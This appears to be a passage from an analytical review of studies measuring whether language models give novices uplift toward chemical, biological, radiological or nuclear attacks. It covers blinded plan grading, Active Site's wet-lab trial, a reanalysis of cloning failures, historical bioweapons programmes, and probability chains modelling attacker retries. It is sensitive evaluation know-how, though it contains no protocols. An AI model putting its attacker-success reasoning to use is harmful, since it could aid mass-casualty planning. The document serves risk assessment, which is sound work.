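revisionist uplift = average score of plans after revision with the model − average score of the same plans before revision.

A model's effect can differ between people starting from nothing and people with a draft because they need different help. Someone starting from nothing may need a structure and a method. Someone with a draft has already chosen these and may need criticism instead, so a model that is good at proposing methods might do little for them. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two situations, so testing only one would have given a misleading answer.

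However, nobody revised a plan without the model, which weakens the comparison for revision. People often improve a draft when they return to it after a break with four more hours to work, and any such improvement would look like an effect of the model. Inviting the control group back for a second day to revise its plans with only the internet would have separated the two effects. The comparison for writing from scratch doesn't have this problem, because both groups had six hours.

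At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff first removed phrases that would have revealed this. The technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts estimated the chances of avoiding the authorities and of carrying out the non-scientific work. Both panels also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. If two experts disagreed widely, another expert also rated the plan.

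Gupta and colleagues count a model as providing material uplift only if at least one measure improves significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people write a plan and when they revise one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model significantly improved an 11-point accuracy rating by 2 points for people writing from scratch and by half a point for people revising. This would not count as material uplift, because the gain in revising is less than 10% of the scale.

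The table gives the main results. The experts' estimates are averages for plans written or revised with the model. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two panels' figures, as the table does, and compared these estimates with how often known plots of each kind had reached the same point.

| Domain | Participants | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical rate |
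|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No | 8% | 17% |

The chemical row shows why rating a model's answers is a poor substitute for a trial with people. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level or better in 69% of cases, the highest share in any domain, yet the technical side of the plans showed no uplift. Participants may have been able to find equally good information online, or may not have made good use of the model's answers.

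### Did the radiological result meet the rule?

In their written results for the radiological domain, Gupta and colleagues report significant technical gains only for people who wrote plans from scratch. They name no measure on which people who revised their plans also gained enough, and in their recommendations they ask why the model gave *generative* uplift. Under their rule, a gain in writing plans from scratch isn't sufficient by itself.

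The experts' overall estimates also suggest that the help was uneven. The technical panel estimated that radiological plans written with the model had a 28% chance of delivery on average, compared with 17% for plans that people had revised with it. Perhaps one measure passed in both comparisons but was left out of the written account, or perhaps the researchers applied the rule less strictly than they stated it. The stated evidence supports a gain for people starting from nothing, but it doesn't establish that the result met the full rule.

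Amazon was still right to act on this result. It trained the model further not to give the kinds of help that had produced the gain, and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

The rule itself can also be criticized for the opposite reason, that it could easily miss a danger. A malicious actor who can write a much better plan from scratch with a model doesn't need it to improve an existing draft too. Requiring gains in both writing and revising reduces false alarms, as does the Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues also used. In the chemical domain, people who revised with the model improved the operational side of their plans by nearly enough to count, but the domain still received a "no". A "no" in the table therefore doesn't rule out some help.

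This also affects how to read Amazon's finding that biology was the least concerning domain. That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's 2.53-fold gain on a biological planning task. If a score rose from 5% to 12.7%, it would be about 2.5 times as high, but the 7.7-point gain would fall short of Amazon's ten-point requirement. The studies also used different models, tasks and amounts of time. Amazon's result is good evidence that one model gave novices limited help with one biological scenario, but much weaker evidence about biology in general.

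### What an untested plan can show

Nobody carries out the plans, so every score is an expert's opinion of what would happen, and experts can disagree widely about the same plans. For the biological plans in Amazon's study, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. Each group knew a different part of the problem and may have assumed that the other part would go fairly well.

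The chemical estimates suggest that graders also have trouble turning their opinions into probabilities. The technical experts gave an 11% chance that an attack would be delivered and an 11% chance that it would cause mass casualties. If both figures were right, almost every delivered attack would cause mass casualties. In the historical records that Gupta and colleagues used, plotters used an agent in 214 chemical plots, and only 11 of those, about 5%, caused a hundred or more casualties. The comparison isn't exact, because many real plotters had smaller aims. Still, such estimates are safer for ranking plans than for forecasting how often they would work.

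The historical comparison can also mislead because a domain is easier to flag if past plotters did badly in it, whatever the model contributes. The 23% estimate for radiological plans easily exceeded its benchmark, partly because that benchmark was only 7% (3 of 42 known radiological plots had led to a release). The same estimate would have fallen below the biological benchmark of 26%.

Scores also depend on how graders treat early mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, someone who missed an early step in a task got no credit for the later ones. Walsh notes that such a person could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. Amazon told its graders to judge each stage as if the previous stages had succeeded. If a model corrected a fatal early mistake in an otherwise sound plan, the same correction would raise the score sharply under OpenAI's approach but only modestly under Amazon's. OpenAI's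 approach is closer to what would happen if the planner never noticed the mistake, while Amazon's is better for finding out which stage a model improves.

Graders may also mistake length for quality. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but suspected that people using only the internet had sometimes found the same details without writing them down. Amazon tried to reduce this problem by telling graders not to penalize short plans that covered the necessary steps. Neither study could fully separate what people knew from what they bothered to write.

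A plan with a low score may still be dangerous, because a real attacker can revise it. Participants had a few hours, a couple of days or, in RAND's study, up to 80 hours each. Someone with a year could show the plan to others, test parts of it and fix a mistake that would have made the first attempt fail. Walsh suggests comparing why plans fail as well as how they score. Two plans might both receive a 3, one because of a gap that a single paper would fill and the other because it depends on a skill the planner doesn't have. A model is much more likely to fix the first problem.

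A high score for a written plan doesn't show that the writer could carry it out. But blinded grading can show whether a model helped someone choose a better method or include a missing step, and a developer can use that to decide which kinds of help to block.

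## Does the help carry over to laboratory work?

A written plan can leave out difficulties that stop people in a laboratory. Novices have to handle unfamiliar equipment, avoid contaminating their samples and notice when something has gone wrong. In the largest public trial, novices with access to models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete a demanding set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, although they got further through most of the individual tasks. A later study of the novices' notebooks found that many failures in one task began when they chose the wrong materials or method, which better advice might have prevented.

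### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported it in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half studied a biological subject, so they probably knew more science than the average member of the public.

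The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous content switched off. This group got new models as they came out, though GPT-5 arrived with only about two weeks left in the study. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using chatbots and seeing AI-written search summaries. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

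Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. The first was accurate pipetting. The next three were growing human cells, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. These three formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to find a method themselves, pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The trial therefore tested how well people could find and apply published methods, as well as their manual skill. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

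The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning, and didn't require participants to use the product of one task in the next. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study outside the sessions or ask other people for help, and a real attacker might do both. The two groups can be compared because they worked under the same conditions, but their results don't show how many novices would succeed at a complete project.

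### What the two groups completed

Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for a benefit from the models. The p-value was 0.759, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
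| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant for any individual task. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

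Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", which is slightly stronger than their main analysis supports. They tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and four independent tests have nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one false positive. A real benefit is still the more likely explanation, because the people with models succeeded more often, worked faster and needed fewer attempts.

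The group with models did better on two of the three core tasks but finished behind on the full sequence. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so completing the sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and cloning. The percentages correspond to 14 people with models who produced the virus and 9 without. Of these, 4 people with models and 5 without also succeeded at cloning. If two more of the 14 had done so, the group with models would have finished ahead. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

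### How the trial could miss a doubling

Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% to complete it with them. A trial with about 75 people in each group has a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the control group would succeed at cloning, but 18% did. For virus production, they had assumed 42%, but 12% succeeded.

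When successes are this rare, even a large proportional gain adds only a few more. In the control group, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a rise in the completion rate to about 12.3%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to a rate of about 17.4%. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting the smaller gain would take about 440 people in each group.

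The trial's risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the control group's completion rate, the interval includes effects ranging from a reduction to 1.6% to an increase to 17%. This uncertainty makes the result weak evidence against a moderate benefit, and the 0.79 is not good evidence that models made people perform worse.

The trial rules out some effect sizes, but whether it refutes the researchers' expectations depends on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The published counts imply a difference between 10 percentage points worse with a model and 7 points better. This range excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned to detect. But the rates they expected, 40.4% and 18.8%, have a ratio of 2.15, which falls within the interval for the risk ratio.

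### Combining the tasks

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few. The model also accounts for differences in skill between participants. Otherwise, one talented person who completed all five tasks would count as five independent pieces of evidence.

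The model estimates that access to AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are sound. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) If 20% of people could complete a task without AI, about 28% would succeed with it, though anything from 15% to 52% would be plausible. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%.

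For the core tasks, the same statistical model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, even though the raw ratio for completing all three was 0.79. The estimate is higher mostly because the model borrows information from other tasks, and participants with language models did better at most of those. This borrowing is reasonable only if help with one task predicts help with another, which it might not. In the participants' chat logs, language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes about DNA sequences and materials in the cloning task, so the true effect on cloning may have been zero or negative while the effect on cell culture was positive.

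Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results. They compared four versions of the model, whose pooled estimates broadly agreed but whose estimates for individual tasks did not. 1.42 is a sensible best guess, but it is weaker evidence than the result for the outcome they had registered in advance.

### Further along, but not finished

Counting only complete successes treats someone who failed at the last step like someone who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the final step of cloning.

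The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got in each task avoids this problem. It gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. That is moderate evidence for each task, though models appeared to help in all of them.

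Partial progress could matter more to an attacker than to a study participant who had only eight weeks. An attacker stuck at the first step may give up, but one who reaches the last step and fails knows what remains and can try again. However, an early lead helps little if the last step is much harder than the others. The cloning task fits this pattern, since the group with models led at every step except the last.

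Between the second week and the eighth, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

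Using the models more did not clearly help. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images people uploaded predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But usage wasn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of biology or language models benefited more from having the models. But the trial recruited only novices, and with 153 participants it could have detected only a very large difference between subgroups.

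Most of the funding came from philanthropic organisations and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that also had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Developers benefit from a finding that their models give little help. The main result was well protected against bias in their favour, because the researchers registered the outcome in advance and settled their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They lowered the standard for success at virus production after the sessions ended, but before seeing which participants this would favour.

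### Two much smaller studies

Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre, ran a simpler experiment of the same kind with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson and colleagues, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five had ChatGPT with the o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet. All ten attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria and could start again once if they failed.

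Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded. A chemical test, the strictest measure, confirmed the expected product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

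Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This was useful in a pilot because it let people continue, but it could have changed the gap between the groups. It could have narrowed the gap by helping people who hadn't found what they needed on the internet, or widened it by teaching people to use ChatGPT. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but that measuring it would take more participants.

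Watching people work in the laboratory can reveal problems that a written exam would miss, because an exam doesn't require anyone to operate equipment. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down.

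Based on this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that laboratory studies should focus on describing how people use AI and largely stop testing for statistical significance. Observation is the better way to find out why a model helps or misleads someone, but people vary so much in ability that only a comparison of large groups can show whether the model made the difference. Active Site's trial made such a comparison while also collecting detailed records of behaviour. Romero-Severson and colleagues make a more useful suggestion, which is to divide a procedure into separate segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the segment before. This would show whether models help with the later stages, which few novices reach.

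Anthropic's 2025 laboratory study was smaller still, with eight people. Hong and colleagues list it among earlier studies that were very small or very short. Two groups of four would differ significantly only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed, so a study of that size would probably miss any smaller effect. It can help researchers design a larger trial, but neither its result nor the Los Alamos result should change anyone's estimate of uplift much.

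### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took Active Site's result as evidence that a lack of laboratory skill held novices back. The original records of the cloning task seemed to support this. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the researchers recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of those went on to succeed. If the other 44 had all started with the right materials, they must have gone wrong in the laboratory work.

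Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, and found a different explanation for many of the failures. Some of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The original record counted their requests as correct, but the notebooks showed that many of these people then used the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they had used in their final attempt.

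| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their final attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had made a final attempt that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable combination and method. Of the 29 people who had both, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% if all 56 are counted as having been in a position to succeed.

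This attributes much of the failure to the models rather than to the participants' manual skills. Choosing the pieces and the method involves reading and reasoning about DNA sequences, which a person can do entirely at a computer. A model that did it correctly would have removed the obstacle without teaching anyone a physical skill. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often got sequences and materials wrong in this task. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people such errors may have stopped.

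The 41% success rate may overstate how many novices could do the laboratory part if a model gave them the right answer, because the 29 people were not a random sample. Those who worked out the right combination may also have been more careful, more persistent or better at following instructions, which would have made them more likely to succeed at the bench. The 31 others might have done worse with the same materials. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether those people would have failed anyway, and they present 41% as an upper limit.

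Even 41% isn't a strict maximum, because the rate for all 60 people would be 72% if every one of the 31 could have succeeded with a workable approach. If none could have, it would be 20%. The true rate is probably nearer 20% than 72%, but we can't tell from these data. The 41% figure is also quite uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

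Classifying people by their final attempt can also misidentify why they failed. Suppose someone chose the right pieces early on, spoiled the experiment through poor technique, wrongly blamed the pieces and switched to others. Their final attempt would show a wrong choice, even though their first failure came from poor technique. Someone who found the right combination only on the last day would have a workable plan in their final attempt but no time to practise it. Classifying every attempt would help separate these cases.

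The figures also cover only people who had models, so they can't show whether models caused more wrong choices than ordinary searching did. That would require the same count for the control group. The original trial found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but it relied on the same records, which turned out to be too generous. The control group did slightly better at cloning overall, with 14 successes to 12, so models gave no visible advantage in the task where their errors seem to have mattered most.

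Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio staff argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. Mak contributed to both pieces. This is a reason to be careful with the interpretation, but not to doubt the counts, which come from the participants' own notebooks. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed despite eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so the notebooks are also evidence that laboratory work is hard.

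### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second finding may matter more for novices, because a model's help suffers less from a user not knowing what to say if the model can request a missing fact or reason around it.

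These findings are about the quality of advice. Nobody in the trial did laboratory work with a 2026 model, and a person can misread correct advice or carry it out badly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a newer test of models, has the same limitation. It measures how well a model plans cloning work, partly with a simulator that can't reproduce every variation in handling or growth. It also gives the model one fixed request, whereas a real user could describe a failed experiment and ask what to change.

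Better advice might have helped more people in the trial with cloning. If 41% of the 60 who requested materials had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. But the core sequence also required producing virus, which only 14 people with models managed. Even perfect cloning advice could not have raised the number who completed the sequence above 14, or 18%, unless the time it saved had also helped people produce the virus. A rate of 18% would be nearly three times the control group's but still below what many experts had expected.

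The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before they saw it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median forecast of 12% for the control group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists overestimated the novices most, with medians of 30% and 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest proportional benefit from AI, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the tasks were for beginners more than how much the models would help.

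Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of the wider danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, given how little the trial could show about moderate effects. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would have roughly doubled their original estimate of the risk, presumably because a novice who can do the laboratory work still faces other obstacles.

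A repeat of the trial should be easier to arrange than the original, which took four people more than a year of dedicated work. According to METR, most of the costs are fixed, so researchers can easily add another model once they have recruited the participants. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many people had started from a wrong choice, and they might now predict higher rates. If the 7% forecast is right, however, a repeat of the same size would produce about five successes with models, again too few to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

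## How much does lack of laboratory skill still hold attackers back?

Most beginners fail at demanding laboratory work, even with a model's help, and specialists disagree about how much protection this gives. Scholars of past weapons programmes tend to think that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making a biological weapon and that language models barely lower it. Several researchers who test AI models reply that people learn the basic skills in weeks and that a model can put much of the rest into words. The evidence suggests that lack of skill still slows novices considerably, but is a weaker obstacle for someone with time to practise and try again.

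### What people can write down, show or only practise

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that science depends on habits and learned practices as well as explicit methods. Zimmer (2026), in *The New York Times*, gives the example of Renee Wegrzyn, who as a young researcher recorded only a fraction of what she did in her laboratory notebook, then had to shorten those records further for publication. Zimmer says this is partly why scientists often can't reproduce published results.

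Jia and colleagues repeat a common division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, "weak" tacit knowledge, is what an expert could explain but rarely does, such as which step of a published method usually goes wrong. Experts can put this in writing when asked. Some of it is already in theses, manuals and online discussions, so a model that is good at literature synthesis may be able to find it.

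"Somatic" tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as knowing how to handle a delicate sample. Written descriptions don't convey it well, but a video can show the movement and a photograph can show a good result. A model can also suggest what went wrong from a learner's own photograph. The learner still has to practise, because no medium conveys how much pressure to use.

"Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a team. A laboratory can write down who does what, but not the shared habits that let colleagues notice and correct one another's mistakes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that no single member fully possesses this knowledge and that it tends to disappear when the team separates. Text, images and video help least with this kind of knowledge. It matters less for projects that one person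 can do alone.

### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. She compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

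Her best-known example is the transfer of a Soviet anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff received samples and extensive written protocols but couldn't make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three additional years of testing. The factory needed five years to achieve production. Its staff were professionals who had state support and documents that no journal would publish, so an outsider with only published papers would presumably have struggled more.

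The programme's organisation made such problems worse. In her reply to reviews of the book by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet authorities interfered in scientific decisions, split projects between institutes and kept each institute's work secret from the others, so discoveries often weren't shared. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. It expanded enormously in its last two decades but failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents.

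Aum Shinrikyo had money and committed members, but it tried to develop several biological agents and never produced a working biological weapon. Philip Egert notes in a book review that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that secrecy is especially damaging because it stops people from sharing what they know. A covert group also tends to choose members more for loyalty than for ability.

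Kathleen Vogel, now at Arizona State University, is more concerned with how governments judge such threats. Her book, summarised in Georgia Tech's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, covers Soviet anthrax work, Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. In a 2013 talk that Patel wrote up, Vogel said analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a weapon requires. More recently, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, she called the use of AI for biological weapons a possible concern that "remains distant". Her cases are good evidence that analysts have overlooked skill, but they don't measure how much skill an attacker needs.

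### What the failures can and can't prove

The history shows that money, documents and determination don't guarantee a weapon, but it is less useful for predicting whether a particular group will fail, partly because failure depends on what the group wanted. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, complained that the book never clearly defines success. An army wants a weapon it can store, aim and use without harming its own troops, but a terrorist may not care about any of these. Hymans also pointed out that the South African programme did supply poisons for assassinations, which was its main task.

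Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she meant a weapon able to cause mass casualties when delivered. The American and Soviet programmes succeeded by this definition, and the other three failed. The definition is reasonable, but it limits her evidence to the most ambitious projects, so we can infer little from it about a group that would settle for a smaller attack.

Lack of skill is also hard to separate from bad management. Alexander Montgomery, who praised the book, observed that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. A small, well-run team might avoid many of those problems. The book's only terrorist case is Aum Shinrikyo, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges that its resources and stability made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are.

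The rarity of biological attacks doesn't prove that lack of skill is the main barrier. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* thought biological weapons were rare partly because they were hard to make and partly because they were bad weapons, slow and difficult to control. If most violent people prefer bombs, few have tested whether they have the skill to make a biological weapon.

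The Stepnogorsk case predates language models. A model resembles both the written protocols, which failed there, and the visiting scientists, whose help worked. Like the scientists, it can answer questions, suggest how to adapt a method to different equipment and respond to a description of a failure. But it can't watch the work and notice a mistake that the user doesn't mention, or pass on details that the designers never published unless it works them out itself.

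In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a model's help would fall short because a novice can't recognise errors in its advice, and because even perfect instructions need adapting to the local water, equipment and staff. The first objection weakens as models make fewer errors. The second is more durable, although a model can help with some of the adapting if its user knows which local conditions to report.

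### The case that skill is a weak barrier

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They propose breaking laboratory know-how into separate capabilities and checking which of these a model can explain. This is more useful than treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier, because it gives evaluators something to test. But the approach can't show that explaining a capability is enough to give it to someone, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes.

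Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned largely from the internet, and had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems. They assert that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

Breivik's case disproves any claim that dangerous technical work always requires an apprenticeship. But his success with explosives is weak evidence about living organisms, which, unlike chemicals, can mutate or die when handled badly. It is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and gave up. He also worked without a language model, so if his case shows that a determined person can learn these skills online, it also suggests that attackers can already do much without a model,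 which would leave less for a model to add.

Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the models' guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because conversations can't show whether a novice could have followed the advice in the lab. The conversations do show that these models could explain more of a difficult process than some safety assessments had assumed.

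Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that critics lump together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn, and they give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
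| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples are convincing evidence that basic laboratory skill is common and that many people can learn it. But students usually have teachers, tested materials and colleagues to ask, and we hear about the amateurs who succeed, not those who fail. None of the examples involves someone working in secret on a dangerous organism.

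The results of the 2025 laboratory trial fit the upper rows of the table fairly well. Most novices learned to pipette accurately within eight weeks, but far fewer completed the harder tasks, partly because of bad advice. But the times in the table are experts' estimates, and experts can forget how hard something was to learn.

Jia and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. If it does, the years needed to develop expert judgment hardly matter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that producing an agent is only an early stage, and that processing, testing and delivering it each require different expertise. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because a full public argument would have to describe the route. The two sides are also partly discussing different attackers. Her evidence is strongest for military-scale weapons, and theirs for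 the basic work a small group would have to do first.

### Multiplying the stages

Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if a plan has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. Olvera concludes that the odds would remain extremely low even if a model helped with some of the steps.

A shorter chain makes it easier to see when this is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 0.2 chance of producing a sound plan, a 0.3 chance of getting what it needs, a 0.1 chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 0.4 chance of delivering the result. If the stages are independent,

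overall chance = 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

| Change | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.24% |
| Planning triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.72% |
| Laboratory success also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.44% |
| Planning and supplies become certain, with no other change | 4% |
| Everything except laboratory work becomes certain | 10% |

Doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance, so help with an easy stage still matters. The laboratory stage limits the overall chance most because the other stages have less room to improve. The chance of success at planning can rise at most fivefold before it reaches 100%. While the chance of laboratory success stays at 10%, no amount of help elsewhere can raise the overall chance above 10%.

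Olvera is therefore right that the overall chance of success can stay low, but going from 0.24% to 1.44% is still a sixfold increase. A single group would still almost certainly fail, but if a thousand groups tried, the expected number of successes would rise from about 2 to about 14. In Olvera's chain, raising three of the seven steps from 50% to 90% would increase the overall chance from 0.8% to 4.6%.

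### What happens when attackers can try again

Multiplying the average success rates for each stage can make the danger look smaller than it is, because a careful and capable group is likely to do better at every stage. Suppose 30% of groups pass each of two stages. Multiplication gives 9% passing both, which is right if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next, but if the same capable groups pass each time, 30% pass both.

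It also assumes that everyone gets one attempt. Someone who fails in the laboratory on Monday can usually start again on Tuesday. With several independent attempts at a stage,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts).

If attackers can try each stage five times, their chances of success at the four stages rise to about 67%, 83%, 41% and 92%, and their overall chance rises from 0.24% to about 21%. If they could attempt delivery only once, the overall chance would be about 9%.

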